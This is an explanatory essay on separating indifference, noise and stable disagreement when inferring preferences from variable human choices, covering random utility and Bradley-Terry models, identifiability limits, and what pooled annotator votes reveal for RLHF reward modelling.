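# Separating indifference from noise when inferring preferences from variable human choices

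## Why the same choice can come out differently

Researchers often infer what people value from what they choose. Economists do this to predict behaviour and judge policies, and companies that train language models do it to learn which answers people like. This is difficult because people often choose differently when they face the same choice again, and different people often disagree. Some of this variation arises because the chooser values the options equally, some is error, and some comes from differences in what people want.

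A company asks its language model whether a first-time buyer should take a fixed or a variable mortgage, and the model writes two answers. Answer A is three sentences long, while answer B fills a page and includes worked figures. The company asks 100 annotators, the people it pays to compare or rate a model's answers, which one is better. The question is a forced choice between A and B, with no option to reply "equally good" or "cannot tell". Fifty annotators choose A and fifty choose B.

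Perhaps every annotator is indifferent, meaning that they value the two answers equally. They read both and chose one only because the form required it. In that case, the company has nothing to fix, since its model can give either answer without making anyone worse off.

The annotators may all have been guessing. Suppose the figures in B contain a mistake that would cost a buyer thousands. All 100 annotators would prefer A if they knew, but none of them can check the arithmetic. The company would be wrong to treat the two answers as equally good. It needs better judges, such as a mortgage adviser, or the same annotators with a calculator and more time.

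Careless clicking produces the same count. An annotator who earns a fixed sum per comparison earns more per hour by not reading. The company should discard such votes and review how it pays annotators. Guessing and careless clicking are both noise, meaning variation in a person's choices that does not come from their values.

An annotator may also be indecisive, meaning she has no settled ranking of the two answers but doesn't value them equally either. For example, she may think A would suit a nervous buyer and B a careful one, but have no view on how to weigh the two. If someone corrected a spelling mistake in A, an indifferent annotator would now lean towards A, while an indecisive one might still be unable to choose. A model that picks one answer decides a question she has left open, so it might do better to explain the trade-off.

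The annotators may instead fall into two groups. Fifty want short answers, fifty want worked figures, and each of them would make the same choice tomorrow. Such stable differences in what people prefer are called heterogeneity. A company that mistook them for indifference would let its model answer either way and disappoint about half of its users, when it could please nearly all of them by asking which they want.

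Some people may vary their answers on purpose because they like to mix their choices. *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2025) lists this deliberate randomisation among six common explanations for a person's changing answers. *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 103 students in Zurich. The students chose between the same two lotteries four times, for 37 pairs of lotteries, with the repeats scattered through the session. Later they could choose the exact mix they wanted for each pair by picking an urn with that proportion of balls. If the students had been mixing on purpose, their repeated choices should have matched the urns, but they did not. In another of the experiments, with 221 people, participants paid for a coin flip only 4.5 percent of the times they could.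 *Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney, 2026) likewise found that under 15 percent of observations fitted a real taste for mixing. Deliberate mixing exists, but it seems to explain only a small part of ordinary inconsistency.

### The random utility model

Most formal work on variable choice goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, his 1927 paper, describes an observer who compares specimens of handwriting for excellence. Each specimen makes an impression that fluctuates from one occasion to the next, and the observer names whichever seems better at that moment. The fluctuations often reverse the order of two specimens when their typical impressions are close together, but rarely when they are far apart.

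Thurstone could therefore infer the distance between two specimens from how often the observer prefers one to the other. In his simplest case, the fluctuations follow a bell curve of the same width for every specimen. If the observer then prefers one specimen 76 percent of the time, the distance between the two is about one standard deviation of a single specimen's fluctuations. If the observer prefers each half the time, the distance is zero.

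When people compare lifted weights, an experimenter can put the cylinders on a scale and find out which judgements were wrong, but nobody can check judgements of handwriting this way. Thurstone accepted this in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, where he described the proportions in such cases as "merely proportions of similar judgments". A researcher who studies preferences also has no independent measure to check against, and so has to estimate both the preference and the noise from the same choices.

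Economists turned Thurstone's idea into the random utility model. Each option has a total value made of a fixed part and a random part:

U(A) = u(A) + ε(A)

The chooser takes the option with the higher total. The utility gap, u(A) − u(B), is how much more A is worth than B, and it is zero when the chooser is indifferent. Even when the gap is positive, the chooser picks B if the random parts favour B by more than the gap.

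In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived a closely related model from a different starting point, the axiom that the odds of choosing A over B should not depend on which other options are available. It follows that each option has a strength, and that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to its strength. The economist Daniel McFadden then applied the approach to whole populations. As he recalled in ACCESS Magazine, he began from the fact that tastes differ. The costs and other attributes of the alternatives set a tipping point in the distribution of tastes, and people on either side of it choose differently. If the bus fare rises, for instance, the tipping point moves, and commuters who only just preferred the bus now drive.

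Thurstone and McFadden used much the same mathematics for different things. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) distinguishes three readings of the random part. It can stand for misperception, where an annotator's taste is fixed but she misjudges the answers a little differently each time. It can stand for changing taste, where she really does want brevity in the morning and detail in the afternoon. Or it can stand for differences between people, where each annotator has consistent preferences and the randomness comes from which annotator the company happens to ask. The equation is the same under every reading, but u means different things. If the random part is misperception, u describes what one person truly prefers. If it is differences between people, u is a population average that possibly nobody in the population holds.

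Thurstone thought it safe to treat a group's judgements like those of a single observer whose judgements fluctuate, "if the group is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of the specimen being judged. The group in the mortgage example is split in this way, into two camps.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

The random utility model that matters most for language models is the Bradley-Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who introduced it in 1929, and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalised it in 1952. Zermelo's interest was the playing strength of competitors in a tournament. The chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Taking the logarithm of each strength gives a score, which plays the part of u, and the formula becomes

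P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. It arises when the random parts follow a Gumbel distribution, which is slightly lopsided. Thurstone's bell-shaped fluctuations produce nearly the same curve.

Suppose answer A has a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.9. The gap is 1.1, which the formula converts to a 75 percent chance of A being chosen. A gap of 2 would give 88 percent, and a gap of 4 would give 98 percent. Adding ten to both scores changes nothing, since the formula uses only the gap. The calculation also works in reverse, so if 75 of 100 annotators choose A, the estimated gap is the natural logarithm of 75/25, or 1.1. If 50 choose A, the estimated gap is zero. That is correct if all 100 annotators are indifferent, but the formula also gives zero if none of them could do the arithmetic, or if 50 prefer A and 50 prefer B.

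### Wider gaps, steadier choices

Random utility models of this sort all predict that choices become more consistent as the utility gap widens. Psychologists have known this pattern for well over a century from perception experiments, in which people judge which of two lights is brighter or which of two sounds is louder, and make fewer mistakes as the difference grows. The curve relating mistakes to the size of the difference is called the psychometric function. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues count the pattern among the most robust facts in psychology, and it also holds for matters of taste, such as favourite colours.

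Testing whether people choose less consistently between options of similar utility takes some care. A researcher who fits a random utility model to a set of choices, then plots consistency against the fitted utility gaps, may well see this pattern even if the choices were random, because the fitting builds it in. In the Zurich experiment, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating each student's utilities from 20 lottery pairs and measuring consistency on 37 others, each shown four times. All but three students contradicted themselves at least once. In 81 percent of cases a student made the same choice all four times, and contradictions were more common when the two lotteries were close in utility. The team found the same pattern in an earlier experiment by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva. Inconsistency in that experiment was above 33 percent for lotteries with expected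 values within $7.25 of each other, and below 7 percent for those at least $15 apart.

Once choices become unanimous, the pattern no longer shows how much more a person values one option than the other. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, pointed out that a person will always take six cents over five, and will always take a large sum over nothing. The two gaps in value are clearly not equal. When choices split evenly, it is easy to conclude that there is no gap at all.

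### Chosen half the time

Frederick Mosteller, a statistician, and Philip Nogee, a doctoral student in psychology, turned that conclusion into a definition. In 1949 they set out to measure what money was worth to ten Harvard undergraduates and five National Guardsmen. Moscati describes the experiment in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*. A subject saw a hand of poker dice and the odds of beating it. He could refuse the gamble, or he could roll and either lose five cents or win a stated prize. The experimenters held the odds fixed and varied the prize to find the sum at which he was indifferent between rolling and refusing.

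Indifference is hard to observe because subjects only accept or refuse. Mosteller and Nogee borrowed Thurstone's method, offered the same gambles repeatedly, and called a subject indifferent when he accepted a gamble half the time. They could then calculate the utility of the prize. If refusing has a utility of 0, losing five cents has a utility of −1, and a subject is indifferent when his chance of winning is one in three, then a third of the prize's utility has to balance two thirds of a unit of loss, so the prize has a utility of 2. Repeating this at seven different odds gave seven points on his utility curve. The method worked for fourteen of the fifteen subjects. The other, an undergraduate, chose so erratically that Mosteller and Nogee could find no curve for him.

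This rule is reasonable for one person in a laboratory. Mosteller and Nogee analysed each subject's choices separately, so an even split could not have come from combining subjects with opposing preferences. But the rule cannot distinguish a subject who values two options equally from one who cannot work out which he values more. The experiment also could not have shown the rule to be wrong, because Mosteller and Nogee calculated the utilities from the gambles that subjects accepted half the time. Only the remaining choices could test anything, and they followed the psychometric pattern, with subjects taking the better option more often when the difference in utility was larger.

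A cruder rule would treat any reversal as a sign of indifference. Under this rule, someone who chooses *a* over *b* and soon afterwards *b* over *a* is indifferent between them, and someone whose choices among three options form a cycle is indifferent among all three. Davidson and Marschak, whose report became a book chapter in 1959, warned that in practice this rule would probably "make indifference all-pervasive". Suppose a person firmly prefers *a* but chooses *b* by mistake one time in ten. She has a 34 percent chance of contradicting herself at least once in four repetitions and an 88 percent chance in twenty, so repeating the question makes a researcher who uses this rule more likely to conclude, wrongly, that she is indifferent.

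In their own work, Davidson and Marschak kept the definition of indifference as choosing each option half the time, and they required subjects to answer every question. They discussed what to do if a subject refused to choose, including rejecting the subject and keeping the hypothesis, but no one refused. They reported that "all subjects were docile," though forcing a choice also hides which subjects were indecisive.

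Dohmen and Gerasimou say they were the first to test the warning systematically. They showed 308 people in Britain and Germany 15 menus of lotteries five times each, and let them put off choosing at a small expected cost. About a quarter made all 75 decisions in line with one stable ranking, and about half of those rankings included at least one tie. So indifference explains some reversals, but for most people even a ranking with ties did not account for every choice.

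### From comparisons to a trained model

The problem also affects language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training them to give answers that people like. RLHF begins with comparisons like the mortgage one. The model writes two answers to a prompt, and an annotator says which is better. Developers collect these votes across many prompts, usually one for each pair of answers.

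They then fit a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. For each comparison, the Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between the two scores (the reward gap) into a probability that the annotator would choose A. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' actual votes as probable as possible. Because the network learns from the content of the answers, it can also score answers that no annotator has seen.

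Researchers have rarely discussed what the randomness in the formula represents. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, observe that the early RLHF papers did not explain it, and they give one set of assumptions that would justify the formula: every answer has a single true value, each annotator perceives that value with a personal bias and reliably picks whichever answer then looks better to her, and the differences in bias follow a logistic distribution. This is the interpretation of random utility as differences between people, except that it treats those differences as deviations from a correct score. It fits annotators who roughly agree on what a good mortgage answer is, but it fits two camps badly because there is no single value for them to deviate from.

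The last step is policy training. The language model, usually called the "policy" at this stage, writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This step doesn't require annotators. The language model learns only from the scores, regardless of how the reward model handles the annotators' disagreements.

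## What one person's choice frequencies can show

Suppose the company now relies on a single annotator. She compares the two mortgage answers thousands of times, never tires, and forgets each comparison before the next. She chooses A 60 percent of the time. Even with this impossibly good data, the company could not tell how much better she thinks A is. Without some assumption about the noise in her choices, it could not even tell whether she thinks A is better.

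### The scale problem

In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60 percent choice rate corresponds to a utility gap of 0.405, the natural logarithm of 60/40. That figure depends on an amount of noise that the formula sets in advance. A more general version includes a scale, s, for how widely the noise spreads:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B))/s))

The choice frequency depends only on the ratio of the gap to the scale. A gap of 0.405 with a scale of 1 gives 60 percent, and so does a gap of 4.05 with a scale of 10. The annotator may therefore care little about the difference and judge precisely, or care ten times as much and judge with ten times as much noise.

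This does no harm as long as her noise has the same scale in every comparison. Picking a scale is then like choosing between metres and feet. But if the scale varies, assuming a single one can put the gaps in the wrong order. Suppose she also compares two short answers, C and D, and chooses C 90 percent of the time. With a scale of 1 throughout, the gap between C and D is 2.2, more than five times the gap between A and B. But short answers are easier to compare. If the scale is 1 for C and D and 10 for A and B, the gaps are 2.2 and 4.05, so she cares more about the difference between A and B even though she chooses between them less consistently.

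When a person chooses two options almost equally often, whether a researcher infers indifference or noise depends on the noise scale. A 52 percent choice rate fits a utility gap of 0.08 with a noise scale of 1, which is close to indifference. It also fits a gap of 4 with a scale of 50, which is a strong preference that noise almost hides.

### The shape problem

Logistic noise is symmetric, so it pushes the annotator towards each option equally often. If her noise is asymmetric, a researcher can get even the direction of her preference wrong. Suppose she values B more by 1, so that u(A) − u(B) = −1. Noise adds 2 to this difference in 60 percent of comparisons and subtracts 3 in the other 40 percent, which averages zero. She then perceives a difference of +1 in 60 percent of comparisons and −4 in the rest, so she chooses A 60 percent of the time.

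This could happen if A reads slightly better but omits a warning about fees. Most of the time she misses the omission and leans towards A, but when she notices it, A seems far worse. An indifferent annotator with the same noise would have impressions of +2 and −3, and would also choose A 60 percent of the time. With this noise, every gap between −2 and 3 produces the same choice rate. Larger gaps can produce it too if the noise is larger. For example, someone who values B more by 100 still chooses A 60 percent of the time if the noise is +101 in 60 percent of comparisons and −151.5 in the rest.

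A researcher who assumes only that noise averages zero cannot infer a preference between any two options from choices. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe this general result as well known to specialists but rarely stated. As long as the annotator sometimes chooses each option, her choice rate is compatible with preferring A, preferring B, or indifference. Assuming that noise averages zero is already generous, because it excludes consistent errors. If she never spots the mistake in B's arithmetic, her impressions are off in the same direction every time, and asking her again does not help.

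Their own example of lopsided noise involves changing attitudes to risk. A person chooses between a guaranteed payment of 1 and a lottery with a one in twenty chance of paying 20. Her utility from an amount z is z^α, where α is equally likely to take any value between 0.4 and 1.4 on each occasion. She takes the lottery when α is above 1, which happens 40 percent of the time. Yet the lottery's average utility is higher by about 0.05, because she sometimes likes it much more than the payment and never likes it much less. A researcher who assumed symmetric noise would conclude that she prefers the payment.

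However, that researcher may not be wrong. Averaging utilities across occasions requires a common unit, which the example sets by giving the certain payment a utility of 1 every time. If the prize of 20 had a utility of 1 every time instead, her choices would stay the same, but the certain payment would have the higher average utility, again by about 0.05. If a person's tastes really change, it is unclear whether she has one underlying preference for a researcher to get wrong. The impossibility result has a clearer meaning when the random part is misperception, because her impressions then vary around a true difference in utility.

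### What each assumption adds

Researchers get past the impossibility result by assuming more about the noise. Stronger assumptions allow stronger conclusions:

| Assumption about the noise | What unlimited choices then show |
|---|---|
| It averages zero | Nothing about which option she prefers |
| Zero is its only median | Which option she prefers, or that she is indifferent |
| It is symmetric around zero, with no gaps in its range | The same |
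| It is symmetric and identical for every pair | Also how she ranks two options that she has compared only with a third |
| It is logistic, with the same unknown scale for every pair | Also how many times larger one utility gap is than another |
| It is logistic, with a known scale | The utility gaps themselves |

If the noise has a median of zero, it pushes an annotator towards A as often as towards B, so an indifferent annotator splits her choices evenly. An even split shows indifference only if zero is the only median. Suppose the noise is always either +1 or −1, with equal probability. Any number between −1 and 1 is then a median, and an annotator who values A more by 0.5 chooses it half the time, just as an indifferent one would. Symmetric noise with no gaps in its range, such as logistic or bell-shaped noise, avoids this problem.

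If the noise is also the same for every pair, a researcher can rank A and B without asking the annotator to compare them. Suppose she chooses A over a third answer, C, 88 percent of the time, and B over C 73 percent of the time. A beats C by more than B does, so she prefers A to B. But suppose the noise differs between pairs. A closely resembles C, which makes them easy to compare and gives a noise scale of 0.5, while B differs from C in length, tone and content, which gives a noise scale of 2. The same percentages then put A ahead of C by 1 and B ahead of C by 2, so she prefers B to A.

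Choices alone cannot confirm any of these assumptions, since nobody can measure her utilities separately and see what noise remains. (Response times, which Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use to get around the problem, are a separate source of evidence.) But choices can contradict an assumption. If she usually chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, no symmetric noise can explain her choices. Under the stricter assumption of logistic noise with a single scale, someone who chooses A over B 60 percent of the time and B over C 60 percent of the time must choose A over C 69 percent of the time, because the utility gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps. If she chooses A over C 80 percent of the time, her noise may not be logistic, its scale may vary, or the answers may have no fixed values for her, and her choices do not show which. Even if she does choose A over C 69 percent of the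 time, lopsided noise that differs from pair to pair would explain her choices equally well.

Buschena and Zilberman (2000), in *Generalized Expected Utility, Heteroscedastic Error, and Path Dependence in Risky Choice*, ran into this problem when they compared theories of how people choose between gambles. Under expected utility theory, people weight the utility of each prize by its probability. Rival theories relax this, for instance by allowing people to give small probabilities too much weight. As Alós-Ferrer and colleagues summarise the results, which theory fit the data better depended on the assumption about noise: the rivals did if the noise had the same spread for every pair of gambles, but none improved on expected utility once the spread could vary. A programming error affected some of the article's numbers and their interpretation, and a correction followed in 2008, so the case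 is more useful as an illustration of the problem than as evidence for any of the theories.

Wilcox points out in *Stochastically More Risk Averse* that giving every pair the same noise has another problem. A person with higher estimated risk aversion is then not necessarily more likely to choose the safer gamble. Wilcox's alternative, contextual utility, lets the noise differ between choices.

### How many answers it takes

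Real annotators also give a limited number of answers. A researcher who wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a departure from an even split, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, needs about 194 answers if the true choice rate is 60 percent. This rises to about 780 for 55 percent and about 4,900 for 52 percent. At one comparison a minute, 4,900 answers would take the annotator more than 80 hours.

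Even then, an equal split would not prove that she is indifferent. If 4,900 answers divided exactly in half, the 95 percent confidence interval for her choice rate would run from 48.6 to 51.4 percent. With logistic noise and a scale of 1, the utility gap could be as large as 0.056 in either direction. With a scale of 10, it could be ten times larger, and the researcher would need a hundred times as many answers to reduce that limit to 0.056. It therefore takes far more data to show that someone is nearly indifferent when her choices are noisy than when they are precise.

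### Separating values from irrationality

A similar problem arises in reward learning, where researchers use a person's behaviour to infer her reward function, a numerical score for each possible action or outcome. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function and a "planner", the process that turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all her biases and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so the difficulty cannot be a lack of data.

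Any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. This can be proved by choosing a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour. An annotator who always chooses A might value A, value nothing and choose A out of habit, or value B and reliably choose what she likes least. Watching her in more situations does not help, because for any reward function, some planner would produce those choices too.

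Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity does not rule out such far-fetched explanations, although people usually dismiss them in favour of simpler ones. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour. If she values nothing, the explanation needs little more than a description of what she does and a planner that copies it. An explanation in which she earns a point for whatever she does and always maximises her points is almost as short. An explanation that people would find sensible has to include more. For instance, it might have to specify how far an irrelevant number sways the price she would pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine.

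The claim that sensible explanations are longer is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with qualitative arguments, such as that people disagree about what is rational and sometimes change their own minds about it. But part of their case does not depend on the conjecture. Any sensible explanation can be reversed, so that the person wants the opposite of what she seems to want and always pursues the opposite of what she wants. The reversed explanation predicts the same behaviour and adds only two minus signs, so it is about as short as the original.

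They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what people tend to want or how they tend to err, and that these "normative assumptions" do not come from observing behaviour. People must already share many of them, since they often agree about what somebody else wants.

### What comparisons leave open

Reward learning from comparisons usually assumes that the noise is logistic. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what an unlimited number of comparisons would determine under this assumption. They studied a person who compares sequences of actions by the total reward of each.

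If a person never makes mistakes, her choices show how she ranks the sequences but not how far apart they are. Mistakes with logistic noise of a known scale also reveal the distances, because she errs more often when two totals are close. The distances matter when outcomes are uncertain. A researcher who knows only that she prefers an excellent answer to an adequate one, and an adequate answer to a harmful one, cannot tell whether she would choose a coin flip between excellent and harmful over a guaranteed adequate answer.

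This advantage depends on knowing the noise. Skalse and colleagues caution that many other kinds of noise would not reveal distances. If the noise's scale is unknown, the scale problem returns, because doubling both that scale and every reward leaves every choice rate unchanged. Gambles can measure distances without relying on noise, much as Mosteller and Nogee did with poker dice. Error-free choices between lotteries over sequences fix the relative sizes of the distances.

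Even with the right noise model, a researcher cannot tell how the reward divides between the steps of a sequence if people compare only whole sequences. For example, if annotators compare complete mortgage answers, the researcher can infer that A is better by 1.1, but not how much any one sentence contributed.

Systematic errors can also be informative. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a person who stands near a hole with a reward on either side. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so an observer can't tell which one she values more. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. An observer who knows about her bias can learn from this which reward she prefers, but one who assumes she is rational would misjudge how much she wants it.

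### How much modest assumptions restore

One reply is that nobody seriously believes anyone reliably chooses what they like least. If it is enough to assume people are roughly sensible, the impossibility results may matter little in practice.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tested a version of this idea in simulation. Simulated people moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares in search of rewards, and most of them had a bias such as overconfidence or short-sightedness. A neural network learned their biases and their rewards together. The researchers then measured how much real reward an agent would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards. When the network began as a nearly rational planner and adapted from there, the agent collected 86.4 percent of the maximum on average. Without that starting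 point, it collected 2.6 percent. Assuming that everyone was rational apart from logistic noise gave 79.7 percent. Most of the performance therefore came from assuming rough rationality, and learning the biases added about seven percentage points.

The assumed model of human error will never be exactly right, so it also matters how much a small mistake in the model affects the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that a tiny mistake can make the inferred reward badly wrong in the worst case, which requires the person to deviate from the model at exactly the actions that the researcher observes. They also proved that, under a smoothness condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Roughly, the condition is that someone who prefers chocolate to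 vanilla never switches to vanilla because chocolate has become more rewarding.

They then recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game and inferred the landing pad's location from how the players flew. Players often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The inferred location was more accurate the closer the assumed model came to how people actually played.

This is good news for reward learning in general, but it doesn't solve the annotator's case. Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify one correct reward, which is in doubt here. They also measure the model's error at the true reward, which they knew because they had placed the landing pad. A researcher who assumes a scale of 1 for an annotator whose real scale is 10 can fit her 60 percent choice rate perfectly, but will infer a utility gap ten times too small. At her real gap of 4.05, the researcher's model would predict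 98 percent, but only someone who already knew the gap could notice the error.

In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) make much weaker assumptions about error. They assume only that a person who strictly prefers one of two options chooses it more than half the time. Her error rate can vary from pair to pair in any way, and the researcher need not know it. The researcher draws many pairs of options at random, asks about each pair once, and selects the preference that contradicts the fewest choices. If the preferences under consideration are reasonably well behaved, the selected preference converges to the true one as the number of pairs grows. The researcher does not need to repeat questions because a choice from one pair is also evidence about similar pairs.

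Being right more often than wrong is still a substantial requirement. The annotator who usually fails to notice that the fee warning is missing does not meet it, and neither does one who is impressed by B's worked figures and cannot see that they are wrong.

The theorem also requires that the researcher almost never draws a pair of options the person is indifferent between. Without this condition, several preferences may fit even unlimited choices, and complete indifference fits any choices. The condition is reasonable for sums of money. Someone may value $50 today exactly as much as $55 next month, but one cent more or less breaks the tie, and a researcher can locate the tie from the person's choices on either side of it. The condition is much less reasonable for written answers. An annotator may care only about whether an answer is correct, and a language model often writes two correct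 answers to the same prompt. She would then face ties regularly, and the company could not use the theorem to identify which of her choices came from them.

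## What pooled votes from many people hide

Companies usually have one forced choice from each of many people rather than thousands of answers from one annotator, and they pool the choices without regard to who made them. If 30 percent of the votes go to option B over option A, a company cannot tell whether those voters consistently prefer B or would have chosen A on another day.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out exactly how much pooled votes leave undetermined. Their model assumes nothing about utilities or the shape of the noise. It considers one question at a time and gives each annotator a stable type, which covers her values, her reading of the instructions and anything else about her that lasts. Her type sets the probabilities that she prefers A, prefers B, or has a "non-binary" response, such as finding the answers tied or impossible to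 compare. If she has a non-binary response but must choose, the model assumes she picks A or B with equal probability.

An annotator's lean is her chance of preferring A minus her chance of preferring B. Someone who always prefers A has a lean of 1, and someone who always prefers B has a lean of −1. Someone who prefers each half the time has a lean of 0, and so does someone who always finds them tied. Three quantities then describe the population:

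- The average direction, μ, is the average lean.
- The stable disagreement, τ, is the variance of the lean from person to person.
- The non-binary share, α, is the average chance of a non-binary response.

The share of votes for A is (1 + μ)/2, so the votes determine μ. They say nothing more about τ and α than that both are at least zero and obey two limits:

α ≤ 1 − |μ|

τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

The limit on α holds because someone who finds the answers tied 60 percent of the time can lean by at most 0.4. The limit on τ holds because the square of a lean is never larger than its size, so the average squared lean is at most 1 − α. The variance is that average minus μ². Saravanan and colleagues construct a population for every combination within these limits, so no analysis of the votes could narrow them.

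An even split means that μ is zero, and it can arise in three very different ways. Everyone's preference may fluctuate at random (τ = 0, α = 0). Half may always prefer A and half always prefer B (τ = 1, α = 0). Or everyone may find the answers tied and flip a coin (τ = 0, α = 1). The response of an annotator who cannot check the mortgage arithmetic is noisy if she forms an impression anyway, and non-binary if she realises that she cannot tell which answer is better.

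### Behind a 70–30 split

A clear majority leaves almost as much open. If 70 percent of votes go to A, μ is 0.4. The non-binary share can be anything from 0 to 0.6. Stable disagreement can reach 0.84 if nobody finds the answers tied, and 0.24 if the non-binary share is 0.6. These are the populations at the four corners of that range:

| Population | α | τ | Votes for A | People who contradict themselves if asked twice | "Tie" answers if the form allows them |
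|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A on 70% of occasions and B on the rest | 0 | 0 | 70% | 42% | 0% |
| 70% always prefer A and 30% always prefer B | 0 | 0.84 | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% always prefer A and 60% always find them tied | 0.6 | 0.24 | 70% | 30% | 60% |
| Everyone finds them tied on 60% of occasions and prefers A on the rest | 0.6 | 0 | 70% | 42% | 60% |

The 30 votes for B may therefore come from 30 people who firmly want B, or from a population in which nobody ever prefers it. Always giving answer A would disappoint 30 percent of people in the first case and no one in the second.

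Collecting more votes does not help distinguish a population with two camps from one without them if both produce the same distribution of votes. Any test that uses only the votes will give each result equally often in both populations. A test that detects two camps 80 percent of the time in the first population will also detect them, wrongly, 80 percent of the time in the second.

Annotators who find two answers tied may not choose between them as if flipping a fair coin. Suppose they always click the answer on the left, and A is on the left. A 70–30 split for A could then mean that 70 percent of annotators find the answers tied and 30 percent prefer B, so A wins easily although nobody prefers it. Showing the answers in random order would correct for this habit, but not for a habit of choosing the longer answer. When the habit is unknown, the votes don't determine even μ.

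### What repeats and a tie option add

The company can measure stable disagreement by asking some people the same question twice. If a vote for A counts as +1 and a vote for B as −1, the product of two votes is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. The chance of disagreement is therefore (1 − average product) / 2.

Votes from two different people are independent and each averages μ, so their product averages μ². Two votes from one person both average her own lean, so their product averages her lean squared. Across the population, the average squared lean is μ² + τ. Subtracting one disagreement rate from the other gives

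(1 − μ²)/2 − (1 − μ² − τ)/2 = τ/2

The stable disagreement between people, τ, is twice the difference between how often two different people disagree and how often one person contradicts herself. With a 70–30 split, two different people disagree 42 percent of the time. If people contradict themselves 30 percent of the time, τ is 2 × (0.42 − 0.30) = 0.24.

The derivation assumes that a person's second answer depends on her type and not on her first answer. Someone who remembers what she chose and repeats it to be consistent will look more settled than she is.

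Asking people the same question again does not reveal the non-binary share, α. In the table, people contradict themselves 42 percent of the time whether their preferences fluctuate or they all often find the answers tied. With a tie option, α is the share of people who use it, provided they report ties faithfully. Whether they do is an empirical question. But a single tie button combines indifference, indecisiveness and refusal. Saravanan and colleagues show that separate buttons for "tied" and "cannot compare" would measure each share if people use them faithfully.

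### When to denoise, personalise or ask again

With all three quantities in hand, a company can apply a simple rule:

1. If the non-binary share is above a threshold, ask a richer question or refrain from deciding.
2. If it is not, but stable disagreement is above a threshold, personalise.
3. If both are low, denoise, which means treating the variation as error around one shared preference.

The non-binary share comes first because Saravanan and colleagues consider it safer to learn more before committing to either of the other responses. But under this rule, the company would ask again even when every annotator is indifferent and either answer would do. Separate buttons would avoid this. Denoising also fails when every annotator is guessing and the votes split evenly, because there is no majority to recover.

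Large, stable disagreements between annotators are not always a reason to personalise either. If half the annotators consistently miss the mistake in B's figures and half consistently catch it, τ is high, but the company should correct the mistake. Annotators who interpret the instructions differently would also produce a high τ.

Saravanan and colleagues tested the rule only on synthetic data generated from their own model. They set both thresholds at 0.15 and simulated questions that called for each of the three actions, with the same vote shares in every group. A rule that used only votes did little better than chance. Adding repeats let it identify when to personalise but not when to ask again. Adding a tie option instead let it identify when to ask again, but it confused the other two actions. Only the rule with both repeats and a tie option worked reliably. The test confirms the mathematics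 but does not show that real annotators behave as the model assumes.

The rule also needs a lot of data for each question. At the distance from the thresholds used in the simulations, the formula requires about 36,000 anonymous votes, 9,100 repeated pairs and 570 answers with a tie option per question to guarantee the right action with 95 percent probability. The formula is conservative, and the simulations used at most 512 votes, 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers with a tie option. Still, RLHF developers usually collect one vote per comparison. They could more realistically estimate averages over many questions, since the identity for stable disagreement also holds on average.

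### Opposite tastes on every question

A company that combines votes on many different questions can still fail completely to find the two camps, as Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. They assume that each person scores an answer by taking a weighted sum of its features, such as length and warmth, using her own weights. Her choices then follow the logistic formula, where σ(t) is the chance that she chooses A when she scores it t higher than B.

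Suppose half the population has one set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite weights. Whenever people in one half score A higher by t, people in the other half score it lower by t. The logistic curve is symmetric, so σ(t) and σ(−t) add up to 1, and the share of votes for A is

½σ(t) + ½σ(−t) = ½

If t is 2, for example, 88 percent of one half and 12 percent of the other choose A, so the pooled vote splits evenly. The same cancellation happens for every pair of answers to every prompt. A population that cares about none of the features would also split evenly on every pair, so no one could tell a sharply divided public from an indifferent one, even with unlimited anonymous votes.

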